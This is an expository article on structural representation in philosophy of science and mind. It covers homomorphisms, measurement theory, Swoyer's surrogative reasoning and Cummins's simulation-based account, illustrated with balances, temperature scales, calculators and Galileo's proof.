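# Structural representation: when the internal state of a model stands for a target system

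## Vehicles, targets and maps that preserve relations

Structural representation is the idea that one thing can stand for another because the relations among its parts mirror relations among the other's parts. In a street map, the usual example, the marks are arranged on the paper roughly as the buildings are arranged in the town. Philosophers have applied the idea to scale models, equations, scientific theories and states of the brain, and lately to the activations inside trained neural networks. Its main modern versions come from the philosophers Chris Swoyer and Robert Cummins. The idea is much older, and most of its exact vocabulary comes from algebra and measurement theory.

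The structural view of representation tries to explain what makes a state inside a model about something else. Ink on paper, a volley of nerve impulses and a list of numbers in a computer don't represent anything by themselves. Something has to connect the ink on a map to the town it represents, and on the structural view a large part of that connection is the relations they share.

Everyday talk about representation conflates three things that need to be distinguished here. The vehicle is the thing that represents, which for a map of a town is the sheet of paper. The target is whatever someone uses the vehicle to represent on a given occasion, or whatever the vehicle has the function of representing, in this case the town. The content is how the town would have to be for the map to be right.

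Suppose a map of a town shows the bridge north of the church, when the bridge is really to the south. The map's content is false of its target, but it is still a map of that town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any acceptable theory to distinguish misrepresentation of this kind from failure to represent at all. Thomson's model of the atom, for example, could be wrong about atoms only because atoms were its target. A structural view has trouble meeting this condition if it holds that a map is about whatever it matches. A map with a misplaced bridge doesn't match the town, so on that account it would be about some other place, or about nothing, and it could never be mistaken. Whatever fixes the target therefore has to be at least partly independent of the match, a point on which Cummins later built a theory of error.

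### Structures and the maps between them

An exact account of "mirroring" requires a definition of structure. A structure is a non-empty set of items together with specified relations among them, written ⟨A, R⟩ for a set A with a single relation R. In this definition, a relation is only the list of which items stand in it to which, so the nature of the relation doesn't matter. For example, if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, the three of them under "older than" have the same structure as three books on a shelf under "to the left of".

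Now take two structures, ⟨A, R⟩ and ⟨B, S⟩, and a function f that assigns an item of B to every item of A. The function is a homomorphism when, for all x and y in A,

if R(x, y), then S(f(x), f(y)).

For example, let A be the members of a family, let R be "is a parent of", and let f send each person to their age. Parents are older than their children, so whenever R holds between two people, "greater than" holds between their ages. The converse fails, because an aunt of 50 is older than her nephew of 20 without being his parent. The definition allows this, and it also allows two cousins of the same age to share one image.

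A homomorphism can therefore be quite weak. This one maps people to numbers, and someone who sees only the numbers 50 and 20 cannot tell who is whose parent. We can read facts about the target off the vehicle only if the condition also holds in the other direction. For this reason Patrick Suppes, in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* (1988), replaces "if … then" with "if and only if" for use in the philosophy of science, while noting that algebraists generally use the one-way version.

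An embedding preserves the relation in both directions and also keeps distinct items distinct:

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y)), and f(x) = f(y) only if x = y.

Mineralogists' hardness numbers give a small case. Send talc to 1, quartz to 7 and diamond to 10, and one mineral is harder than another exactly when its number is larger. The three minerals now have a faithful copy inside the number line, with most of the number line left over. (Suppes uses "embedding" a little more loosely and lets several items share an image.)

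An isomorphism is an embedding with nothing left over, so that every item of B is the image of some item of A. Suppes's example pairs the whole numbers under addition with the powers of 2 under multiplication, by the rule f(n) = 2ⁿ. Adding on one side corresponds to multiplying on the other, because

f(m + n) = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ = 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = f(m) × f(n),

and every power of 2 comes from exactly one whole number. (An operation such as addition counts as a relation here, the three-place relation that m and n bear to their sum.)

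An isomorphism has to preserve relations as well as match elements one to one, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* defines it by one-to-one matching alone. Its example pairs the letters of the alphabet with the numbers 1 to 26. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, all of which preserve the number of letters, but only one matches alphabetical order to numerical order. In *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (2019), Alistair Isaac argues that asking whether two things are isomorphic has no definite meaning until someone states which relations the map must preserve. The whole numbers and the fractions are isomorphic if only the size of the two sets matters, because their members can be matched one to one. They are not isomorphic if order matters, because there is a third fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3.

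### Weights on a balance

Most of the examples so far start with things that already have numbers. The theory of measurement starts earlier, with physical objects and what people can observe of them, and addresses what justifies assigning numbers to them.

Take an equal-arm balance and three objects a, b and c, which weigh 2, 3 and 5 units. Forget the units for a moment. What an observer sees is that c outweighs b, that b outweighs a, and that a and b placed together in one pan balance c in the other. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, write such observations as a structure: a set of objects, an ordering ≿ ("outweighs or balances") and an operation ∘ ("placed together with"). Beside it they set a numerical structure, the positive real numbers with ≥ and +. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory* (2002), give the two conditions that a map f from objects to numbers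 has to meet:

f(x) ≥ f(y) if and only if x ≿ y

f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y)

If f(a) = 2, f(b) = 3 and f(c) = 5, both conditions hold. "Balances" corresponds to equality and "placed together" to addition, so the observation that a and b together balance c becomes 2 + 3 = 5. Because 5 + 3 = 4 × 2, we can infer without using the balance that c and b together will balance four copies of a. Swoyer calls this kind of inference surrogative reasoning.

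The pair a ∘ b and the single object c are physically distinct, but both get the number 5, so the map is not one-to-one. Measurement theorists therefore call it a homomorphism, in Suppes's two-way sense. They can recover an isomorphism by treating all the objects that balance each other as a single item.

Whether a suitable f exists depends on how the balance behaves. Luce and Suppes list testable conditions: the order and grouping in which objects go into a pan make no difference, adding the same object to both sides never changes which side is heavier, and an object together with a duplicate of itself outweighs the object alone. Two further assumptions are harder to check. One is that enough copies of any object, however light, will weigh at least as much as any other object. The other is that whenever one object outweighs another, some third object is light enough to be added to the lighter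 one without making up the difference. If all of these hold, f provably exists. On a balance with a sticky pivot, some of the conditions would fail, and some predictions based on the numbers would be wrong.

A representation theorem is a proof that every structure meeting certain conditions has a counterpart in some familiar class, such as structures made of numbers. In a simple example, Suppes proves that every finite weak ordering has a homomorphism into the numbers. A weak ordering is a transitive relation, like "at least as hard as", that compares any two items and allows ties. To construct the homomorphism, Suppes groups tied items together, puts the groups in order, and assigns 1 to every item in the first group, 2 to every item in the second, and so on.

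The word "finite" is needed because real numbers cannot mirror every infinite ordering. The points of a plane can be ordered as a dictionary orders words, by first coordinate and then, among points with the same first coordinate, by second. Suppose some f assigned real numbers to these points in the right order. For each x, the points (x, 0) and (x, 1) would get two different numbers with an interval between them, and the intervals for different values of x would not overlap. There are uncountably many values of x, but the number line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals, so no such f exists.

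### What a map keeps and what it loses

If a map into the numbers exists, there are usually many. The three weights could also be 4, 6 and 10, in units half the size, or 4, 8 and 32, with "placed together" matched to multiplication instead of addition, since 4 × 8 = 32. Suppes points out that there are no mathematical grounds for preferring the additive version. Some features of the numbers therefore reflect the objects, while others come from the choice of unit or operation. Measurement theorists separate the two by asking which features stay the same under every permissible change of numbers.

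Temperature is the standard illustration. The unit and zero of the Celsius scale are both conventional, so converting each reading x to αx + β, with α positive, gives an equally good scale. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit. Here are the temperatures of three bodies of water on three scales.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50 | 283.15 |
| Second | 20 | 68 | 293.15 |
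| Third | 40 | 104 | 313.15 |
| Second ÷ first | 2 | 1.36 | 1.035 |
| (Third − second) ÷ (second − first) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The order of the three is the same in every column, and so is the last row. The step from the second to the third is twice the step from the first to the second on any of the scales, because subtraction removes β and division then removes α. The plain ratio changes from column to column. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point with 60 and 30 degrees, and attributes the mistake to the arbitrary zero. The kelvin scale's zero is not arbitrary, so the ratio is meaningful there, and the warmer water is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

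One map can thus be faithful in some relations and misleading in others, without showing which are which. In an example from Suppes, a psychologist divides each person's test score by age and proposes that a lower quotient means lower intelligence. One person scores 3 at age 7 and another scores 7 at age 12, so the first has the lower quotient (3/7 against 7/12). But if the scores carry only an order, the 3 can be relabelled as a 6 without losing anything the test measured, and the first person then has the higher quotient (6/7). The comparison therefore fails Suppes's criterion, by which a numerical statement is empirically meaningful only if no such relabelling changes whether it is true.

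### One relation mirroring another

None of the definitions requires R and S to be the same relation. On a street map they nearly are, since distance on the page represents distance on the ground. This probably makes maps seem a better model for representation in general than they are. In Isaac's example, a topographic map, the relations differ more, because closer contour lines represent steeper ground.

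A vehicle can preserve some of its target's relations without sharing its spatial layout. Suppose three villages lie along a straight road, with 1 kilometre from the first to the second, 2 from the second to the third, and therefore 3 from the first to the third. Suppose also that three nerve cells, one for each village, are joined by connections whose strengths for those same pairs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so that a stronger connection corresponds to a shorter distance. The cells can be anywhere in the brain, because their positions play no part in the correspondence. The connections preserve the order of the distances but not how they add up, since the two shorter distances sum to the longest while 0.8 and 0.5 do not sum to 0.1. A system could use the strengths to pick the nearest village, but it would go wrong if it added them up to plan a journey.

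### Earlier versions of the idea

Leibniz said that one thing "expresses" another when there is a regular relation between them, as an ellipse expresses a circle or a map expresses a piece of land. Duncan (2014), in *Leibniz on the Expression of God*, reports a continuing dispute over whether Leibniz meant isomorphism or something looser. Leibniz also held that speech expresses thought and that every effect expresses its cause, and it is hard to find one exact relation that covers all these cases.

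Two centuries later, the physicist Heinrich Hertz set a more specific requirement in *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), in a passage quoted in Hüttemann's *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*. Hertz describes theories as images that we form of things, and requires that what follows from the image in thought be an image of what follows from the thing in nature. If we work out the consequences of the image and then translate them, the result must match what happens in nature. Hertz adds that images need not conform to things in any other respect. Around the same time, Hermann von Helmholtz (1887) and Otto Hölder (1901) laid the foundations of measurement theory, whose representation theorems state when such a translation exists for particular kinds of structure.

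In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik applied the idea to the mind. He defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of several frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the tide does. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems work the same way. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out an action in the model and avoid a danger before meeting it. Craik also thought that every such model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates.

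In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the mental version its usual name, second-order isomorphism. Shapes that resemble each other should go with inner states that resemble each other, but the inner state that goes with a square need not be square. Choe (2002), in *Second Order Isomorphism*, objects that people commonly read this as a claim about static representations, and proposes giving the inner states and their relations an active role.

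## Swoyer on reasoning about one thing by means of another

We can find the distance between two villages by putting a ruler on a map instead of walking the road. Hertz and Craik had this kind of substitution in mind, and Chris Swoyer's paper *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning* (1991) offers a general theory of it. Swoyer argues that many kinds of representation that seem to have little in common are species of one relation, structural representation, which depends on a structure shared by the vehicle and the target. Swoyer thinks this relation is important because it lets us draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the vehicle.

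The thesis concerns many kinds of representation but need not cover all of them. The name "Paris" stands for Paris, but nobody can work out where the city's river runs by studying the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses surrogative reasoning to distinguish models from such labels.

### The definition

Swoyer's definition is weaker than isomorphism because it treats each relation separately. Take a target, a vehicle and a function f from the items of the target to the items of the vehicle, and pair each relation R of the target with a relation S of the vehicle. The function preserves R when it meets the homomorphism condition for that pair: if R holds between two items, S holds between their images. It counter-preserves R when the converse holds, so that for all x and y,

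if S(f(x), f(y)), then R(x, y).

Swoyer then uses two lists of relations, Δ and Ψ. A function is a Δ/Ψ-morphism when it preserves every relation in Δ and counter-preserves every relation in Ψ. A relation can be on both lists, one, or neither.

The more familiar maps are special cases. An ordinary homomorphism has every relation in Δ and need not have any in Ψ, while Suppes's two-way version has every relation in both. An isomorphism must also match the items one to one with nothing left over. The map from weighed objects to numbers isn't one to one and leaves some numbers unused, yet we can still use the numbers to reason about the weights, so such reasoning doesn't require an isomorphism.

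If both lists are empty, every function qualifies. A claim of structural representation therefore gives us very little information until someone fills in the lists, which can be hard to do. A street map's key largely supplies them. But in an oil painting, as Isaac points out, the thickness of the paint varies, and whether those differences represent anything may depend on the painting.

### Three steps on a balance

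Suppose a laboratory has many copies of the objects a, b and c, and nobody has yet assigned numbers to them. Someone observes that two copies of b balance three copies of a, and that one copy of c balances an a and a b together. Will two copies of c balance five copies of a?

The first step is to encode the observations. Let f(x) be the weight of x, whatever it turns out to be. "Balances" becomes equality and "placed together" becomes addition, which gives

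2f(b) = 3f(a)

f(c) = f(a) + f(b).

The second step is to derive something from these equations. Doubling the second one and then substituting from the first gives

2f(c) = 2f(a) + 2f(b) = 2f(a) + 3f(a) = 5f(a).

The third step is to decode the result. We translate equality back into "balances" and predict, without any weighing beyond the original observations, that two copies of c will balance five copies of a.

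The second step is pure arithmetic, and it can include lines that describe nothing in the laboratory. We could have written f(b) = 1.5f(a), even if no object there weighs half as much as a. Only the lines that we encode or decode have to correspond to something physical. This is a large part of the appeal of numbers, since we can use all of algebra without first finding a physical meaning for each line. Suppes counts more efficient computation among the main goals of numerical representation.

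R. I. G. Hughes later divided the use of scientific models in a similar way, into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The model denotes its target, the user demonstrates a result within the model, and the user then interprets that result as a claim about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia complains that Hughes has little to say about what interpreting a result involves. Swoyer's definition supplies part of the answer, because the list Ψ determines which positive results a user can safely translate back. (Gabriele Contessa later separated the question of whether an interpretation permits a conclusion from the question of whether the conclusion is true.)

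### Which direction justifies which inference

On a good balance f both preserves and counter-preserves "outweighs", but on a worse one it may only preserve the relation. Suppose friction keeps the pans level until one load exceeds the other by at least 1 gram. Let R(x, y) mean that x tips this balance against y, and let f give each object's true weight in grams. Whenever x tips the balance against y, f(x) is greater than f(y), so f preserves R and we can safely encode every tip we see as an inequality. But f does not counter-preserve R, because an object of 5.4 grams will not tip the balance against one of 5 grams. Anyone who decoded "5.4 is greater than 5" as a prediction that the balance would tip would be wrong.

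For the opposite case, let R be "outweighs", and suppose the balance is good but the clerk drops the fraction from every weight, so that both objects go into the ledger as 5. Decoding is safe, because if the ledger has a larger number for x than for y, then x does outweigh y. But encoding is not safe, because the 5.4-gram object outweighs the other and the ledger gives both the same number.

So preservation from target to vehicle justifies encoding, and preservation from vehicle to target justifies decoding. Each condition also supports inferences about relations that do not hold. In the example of the balance with friction, because 5 is not greater than 5.4, we can conclude that the lighter object will not tip the balance against the heavier one.

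| | What we may encode | What we may decode |
|---|---|---|
| f preserves R | "R holds" as "S holds" | "S fails" as "R fails" |
| f counter-preserves R | "R fails" as "S fails" | "S holds" as "R holds" |

A one-way homomorphism is therefore more useful for surrogative reasoning than it may seem. For example, by mapping people to their ages, we can conclude that a ten-year-old is not the parent of a forty-year-old, although we cannot conclude from the map that anyone is anyone's parent.

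A relation on neither list supports no inference, and most vehicles have many such relations. In the original units c weighs 5, which is an odd number, but its oddness comes from the choice of unit and has no counterpart among the weights. Two identical objects of 2.5 units each would balance c, so it would be a mistake to infer from the oddness of 5 that no two identical objects could.

Scientific models can mislead in the same way, and the mistake is often harder to spot. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, classify such errors by which direction of preservation fails. A model abstracts when a relation holds in the target but its counterpart fails in the model, and it pretends when the counterpart holds in the model but the relation fails in the target. When a model does both to the same items, they say it simulates, a use of the word unrelated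 to Cummins's.

Pero and Suárez's example is the model of a gas as a crowd of tiny elastic balls, like billiard balls. The model involves pretence, because billiard balls are hard and shiny and gas molecules are neither. It also involves abstraction, because a gas conducts heat and expands freely into empty space, and nothing in the system of balls corresponds to this. They quote the physicist Norman Campbell, who reported that the model makes the viscosity of a gas depend on the size and shape of its container, while in experiments it depends only on density and temperature. A physicist could therefore carry out the derivation correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the gas.

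### Numbers, sentences, minds and worlds

Swoyer applies the account to several subjects, some of which do not look like cases of representation. One is the reduction of the natural numbers to sets. Mathematicians can build a copy of the numbers from the empty set, ∅, alone. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is ∅, 1 is {∅} and 2 is {∅, {∅}}. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the previous number, so 2 is {{∅}}. Both versions give correct arithmetic, but 1 is a member of 3 only in von Neumann's.

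Paul Benacerraf argued in *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), which Swoyer cites, that numbers cannot be sets of either kind, because nothing favours one choice over the other. If the reduction is a case of structural representation, there is no need to choose, because both families of sets represent the numbers and preserve the relations that matter to arithmetic. Asking whether 1 is a member of 3 is then like asking whether the weight of c is odd. This is harmless for arithmetic, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to show that there are no numbers over and above sets, because sets could stand in for numbers even if there were.

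Compositional semantics is the study of how the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Richard Montague's *Universal Grammar*, another of Swoyer's references, treats this dependence as a homomorphism from expressions to meanings. Numerals give a small example. If m assigns each arithmetical expression the number it names, then

m("27 + 15") = m("27") + m("15").

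A child who adds in columns works only with digits, carrying a 1 and writing "42", and the rules guarantee that "42" names the sum. The map here runs from vehicle to target, so preserving relations along it justifies decoding. A map from numbers to numerals would hardly work, because "12" and "XII" name the same number. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, also maps vehicles to targets, and requires that a relation hold between two vehicles if and only if the corresponding relation holds between their targets. This allows positive facts to be both encoded and decoded.

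On mental representation, Swoyer cites Janellen Huttenlocher's 1968 work on spatial images in reasoning. A person told that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal may imagine the three in a row. Because the order in the row corresponds to the order of heights, the person can read off the row that Ann is taller than Cal. Swoyer also cites Metzler and Shepard's studies of mental rotation, in which people compare two drawings of solid shapes and take longer the further they would have to turn one shape to match the other. This suggests that the inner process passes through states corresponding to the intermediate positions.

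The third step of surrogative reasoning, decoding, is harder to find in a brain than in a laboratory. A physicist decodes an equation by knowing what the symbols stand for. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, notes that we cannot explain inner representations by positing little interpreters inside the head, since we would then have to explain how the interpreters understand them. Whatever decodes a brain state has to be part of the brain's ordinary working, perhaps the way the state guides action. In his account of s-representation, Cummins emphasizes the middle step, where a system simulates a function.

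Swoyer is more tentative about possible-worlds semantics, which models a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "And" then corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and one proposition entails another when its set lies inside the other's. But "2 + 2 = 4" and "every square has four sides" are both true in every world, so they get the same set, although they seem to be different propositions. If the sets merely represent propositions, this is no more of a problem than a ∘ b and c having the same weight. This view would also explain how the formal theory can be useful to someone who doubts that propositions are sets of worlds.

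### Making a representation, or making it useful

In Swoyer's statement of the thesis, structural representation depends on a common structure and is important because of the reasoning that structure allows. This makes shared structure necessary for structural representation, but not sufficient for representation. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 fit three lengths of rope as well as three weights, so something else has to settle which of them a given list of numbers is about.

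Later writers have nonetheless associated Swoyer with stronger claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Δ/Ψ-morphisms among the proposed replacements for isomorphism in accounts of what makes a model represent its target. Artiga counts Swoyer among philosophers who consider a mechanism a clear case of representation because it uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task.

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific representation: against similarity and isomorphism*, distinguishes the means of representation, which people rely on when they reason with a representation, from its constituents, which make it a representation. An example from Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen shows the difference. According to them, a diner can make the salt shaker stand for Madagascar just by declaring that it does. Nobody learns anything about Madagascar from this. But suppose that the pepper mill stands for Mozambique,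 that right corresponds to east, and that the salt is to the right of the pepper. The spatial relation is then a means by which the diner can infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique.

The first objections to the view that shared structure constitutes representation are logical. Everything has the same structure as itself, yet most things do not represent themselves, and replacing isomorphism with a weaker map does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a pendulum and a suitable electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, so structure alone cannot determine which of them an equation describes.

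Pero and Suárez argue that most scientific models abstract, so even a one-way homomorphism is too much to require of them. Swoyer's lists can allow for abstraction, since a physicist can leave viscosity off both, but error is a further problem. A physicist who wrongly puts viscosity in Ψ has specified a Δ/Ψ-morphism that doesn't exist. If the model represents the gas because the map exists, this physicist has no representation of the gas. The misplaced bridge raised the same problem for street maps.

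In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, Bartels (2006) argues that a homomorphism determines only what a vehicle could represent, while a separate mechanism, either someone's intention or a causal link, picks out the actual target. If the vehicle doesn't match that target, it misrepresents it. Pero and Suárez reply that the mechanism alone fixes the target, since it can pick one out whether or not the vehicle matches it. They seem to be right about this, though they accept that structural maps can still help in judging accuracy.

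Treating shared structure as a means of representation avoids most of these difficulties, but it is only one of several means. Suárez holds that isomorphism is a common means of representation but not a universal one. Elsewhere he makes the capacity for surrogative reasoning a condition of representation, without explaining that capacity by shared structure. Michel Ghins, by contrast, holds in *The structural view of representation* (2025) that some transfer of structure is necessary for a representation to succeed, but not sufficient. In *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, Chakravartty (2009) contrasts theories that emphasise objective relations such as isomorphism with theories that emphasise what people do with representations, and says the conflict between them is only apparent. Swoyer's account has elements of both, since he defines structural representation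 by a relation and values it for the reasoning it allows.

Artiga attributes to Swoyer and others the claim that use of the correspondence is what matters, but this claim has critics. Nicholas Shea observes in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that the users of a representation often don't rely on an isomorphism even where a clear one exists, so a theory of content has to require that they do. Morgan objects that simple detectors and mechanisms in plants also meet the usual conditions for structural representation.

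## Cummins on representing by simulating

Swoyer's physicist encodes a problem, works on the numbers and decodes the result. A pocket calculator carries out the middle step with nobody inside it to encode or decode, and Robert Cummins starts his theory of representation from machines of this kind. The computational theory of cognition holds that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) asks what representation would have to be for that theory to be true and explanatory. He limits the question to this theory because he thinks it naive to suppose that common sense, neuroscience and computational psychology all use the same notion of mental representation.

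In much of the book, Cummins argues against other accounts of representation. Words and road signs plausibly get their meaning from what people intend by them, but mental states can't, because nobody uses the states in their own head to tell anyone anything, as *Mental Representation and Meaning*, the second chapter, points out. Similarity doesn't explain mental representation either, since a brain state that represents a red rubber ball is neither red nor rubber. A third proposal is that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, as certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something moves. Cummins thinks this gets the explanation backwards, because computational psychologists appeal to representations to explain how a system gets into states that vary with the world. He presents his alternative in the eighth chapter, *Interpretational Semantics*.

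### Why an adding machine adds

Addition takes two numbers to their sum. Numbers are not states of a machine, or of anything else physical, so it isn't obvious how a machine could add. Cummins answers by distinguishing two relations between a machine and a function. A machine satisfies a function when the function's inputs and outputs are literally states of the machine. An adding machine satisfies a function g, which takes a sequence of key presses (clear, a first numeral, plus, a second numeral, equals) to a state of the display. It instantiates addition, which is a different function, when there is an interpretation I that assigns numbers to the key presses and displays in such a way that

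g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Here x is a sequence of key presses, I(x) is the pair of numbers entered, and y is a display. For 2 + 3, these are related as follows.

| | Start | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | the pair 2, 3 | addition | 5 |
| Machine | clear, "2", plus, "3", equals | g | display of "5" |

Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge with an upper and a lower span between two towers. Addition is the upper span, g is the lower span, and the interpretation is the two towers. From the key presses, we can go up to the numbers 2 and 3 and cross by addition to 5, or we can cross by the machine to the display and then go up. If the machine is an adder, both routes end at the same number.

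The interpretation maps vehicles to targets, as Montague's maps expressions to meanings, so we can safely decode whatever display comes up. The formula also requires that any display standing for the correct sum be the one that comes up. That would fail if "5" and "05" were different displays that both stood for 5, since only one of them can appear. The formula doesn't restrict key presses in this way, so "02" can be a second way of entering 2.

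A full explanation of how the machine adds must also cover why it satisfies g. A set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing anything. An adding machine usually satisfies g by computing it, which for Cummins means executing a program. The program breaks g into steps that the machine can satisfy directly, and the output of each step causes the next. The program explains why particular key presses lead to a particular display, and the interpretation explains why the process counts as addition.

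Suppose a repair swaps the shapes "5" and "7" on the display. Pressing 2 + 3 now brings up "7", and pressing 3 + 4 brings up "5". To us the shape "7" still means seven, but the formula still holds if we interpret a displayed "7" as five, so in the machine it represents five. Cummins argues that we couldn't describe a display as scrambled unless its states had a meaning in the machine apart from their conventional one.

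The machine's states represent numbers only because of the mapping between g and addition. Cummins's thesis is that representing numbers involves no "further fact" beyond instantiating addition. In a sense, the machine adds because it represents numbers, but he thinks it more important that "it represents numbers because it adds". Archaeologists might dig up a device and know from documents that it was an adding machine. They could turn the handle, but the results would look random until they found an interpretation under which its movements are sums. They would then know both how to use the device and what its states represent.

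This raises the worry that representation no longer explains anything. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that a symbol's effects inside a system depend only on its non-semantic properties, such as its shape, so psychologists can leave its meaning out. Cummins agrees that meaning has no causal effect inside the machine. But a complete list of which key presses cause which displays would leave out addition, which is what we wanted to explain. Someone following a recipe for hollandaise sauce also executes a program that turns inputs into an output, but we don't call the sauce a representation because we have no reason to see the cooking as an instance of some other function.

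In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes a physical adder much as Cummins does, as a device whose causally related states map to two numbers and their sum, and notes the similarity.

### Galileo's triangle

Calculators are made to represent numbers, so they may seem too easy a case. Cummins's second example is Galileo's geometrical proof that two moving bodies cover the same distance. One starts from rest and accelerates uniformly, reaching speed v after time t. The other travels for the same time at a constant speed of v/2.

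The proof uses a triangle and a rectangle of the same height. The height represents the time t. The base of the triangle represents the final speed v, and the base of the rectangle, half as long, represents the constant speed v/2. The areas represent the distances travelled:

area of the rectangle = t × v/2

area of the triangle = ½ × t × v.

These are equal, so the distances are equal. For example, if the first body reaches 20 metres per second after 10 seconds, both bodies will have covered 100 metres.

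Cummins first discusses the figure in the chapter after *Mental Representation and Meaning*, as evidence against the similarity theory. Its lines represent times and speeds, while its areas represent distances, which one would expect to be shown as lines. The figure does not show either body's path. It works because the laws of geometry constrain the lines and areas in the same way that the laws of motion constrain the times, speeds and distances. In the Tower Bridge picture, the upper span maps the distance covered by the body moving at a steady speed to the distance covered by the accelerating one, and the lower span maps the area of the rectangle to the area of the triangle.

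Galileo also chose what the lines and areas would stand for, but Cummins distinguishes intending to represent something from succeeding. Suppose someone uses a straight-line equation for the distance a stone falls. The stone falls about 5, 20 and 45 metres in 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but the straight line through the first two points gives 35 metres for the third. Nobody would say that the equation represents the relation between time and distance in free fall just because its author meant it to. Cummins calls an interpretation "proper" when, under it, changes in one system match changes in the other.

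Cummins calls what the calculator and the figure have in common s-representation, where "s" stands for simulation. The letter is easily misread as "structural" or "surrogate", because later writers often use a capital S for inner states that guide behaviour by resembling the environment in structure. The word "surrogate" doesn't appear in the chapter that introduces s-representation. The nearest phrase is in the book's opening chapter, where Cummins writes that thinking about things seems to require something to "go proxy" for them. He presents this as the intuition behind the similarity theory, which he later rejects.

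The association with surrogates seems to come mainly from William Ramsey, whose book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) connects Cummins's notion with Swoyer's surrogative reasoning. In *Maps, Models and Computational Simulations in the Brain* (2018), Ramsey uses the word "proxies" for what a model puts in place of a target's parts and relations. The association is natural because Galileo's figure is a good instrument for surrogative reasoning. But Swoyer's term describes what someone does with a representation, while Cummins's describes a relation between two functions that can hold whether or not anyone reasons with either.

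### What follows from "no further fact"

Simulation can be better or worse, so s-representation comes in degrees. An eight-digit calculator displays the wrong answer for 99,999,999 + 1, so strictly speaking it doesn't satisfy the formula, but it still simulates addition very well. Cummins says the same of Galileo's geometry, which could not simulate mechanics exactly but was much better than its competitors.

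Cummins concludes that misrepresentation differs only in degree from failure to represent. A failure counts as misrepresentation when it isn't too bad. This conflicts with the common demand that a theory of representation separate the two cleanly. Cummins can still say that Ptolemaic astronomers misrepresented the planets, because their system tracked the planets' positions in the sky fairly well. A hopeless theory of the planets is harder for him to account for. It would simulate nothing in the heavens and so represent nothing in them, yet it seems natural to call it a bad theory of the planets.

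How good a simulation is depends on what it simulates. Galileo's figures represent moving bodies imperfectly and plane figures in Euclidean space perfectly. Cummins thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which of the two they really represent.

This relativity lets Cummins avoid the disjunction problem, which faces theories that base representation on causes or covariation. If a state represents cows because cows cause it, and a horse on a dark night causes it too, then the state apparently represents "cow or horse", and applying it to the horse isn't a mistake. Cummins accepts that we can always redescribe an imperfect simulation of one thing as a perfect simulation of something else. But both descriptions are true, so the system is still simulating the original target imperfectly.

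What a symbol represents depends on the processes that operate on it. A bridge-playing program might keep a list that its author means to represent an opponent's hand. To an English reader, the entry "K-clubs" represents the king of clubs. But if a bug stops the program from deleting cards the opponent has played, the list no longer tracks the hand after a few tricks. Fixing the deletion routine would restore the representation without changing the list's format. It is often hard to tell whether the list or the routine is at fault, and economists have the same trouble with a model that fits their data badly.

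Cummins holds that there is no settled answer to what a symbol represents before we consider how the system processes it. He therefore rejects the idea that a representation first picks something out and the system then uses it, as a speaker first names a person and then says something about them.

### Why Cummins accepts cheap content

If the calculator represents numbers because some interpretation makes g into addition, it will represent other things under other interpretations. If each numeral n stands for 2ⁿ, as in Suppes's pairing, then pressing 2 + 3 multiplies 4 by 8, and the "5" on the display stands for 32. Cummins's own example uses Gödel numbers, the code numbers that logicians assign to expressions. Any adding machine also simulates the function that takes the Gödel number of "2 + 3" to the Gödel number of "5".

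Cummins concedes that a machine that represents one function in this sense also represents many others. He replies that this doesn't matter when the aim is to explain why the machine adds. It adds because it computes g and g maps onto addition, and this explanation still holds if someone discovers that g also maps onto a function on code numbers. Defenders of covariation can't easily give the same reply, since they were trying to find the one thing that a state represents.

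Cummins sets two restrictions, though he admits that he can't define either. The interpretation must be fairly direct, so that the machine does the computing and not the interpretation. The target also can't be contrived, like a function that is just like addition except that Richard Nixon takes the place of the number 5. He also doesn't think we could get a single content by choosing the interpretation that matches a state's function in the larger system, because that function can be reinterpreted too.

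The defence seems right for calculators, where we choose what to explain. If we ask about addition, the other interpretations are harmless. It is less satisfying for an animal's brain, because we would like the animal's mistakes to be mistakes whichever question a psychologist asks. Cummins openly restricts S-representation to the kind of representation that computational explanations require, and he does not identify it with the content of beliefs and desires.

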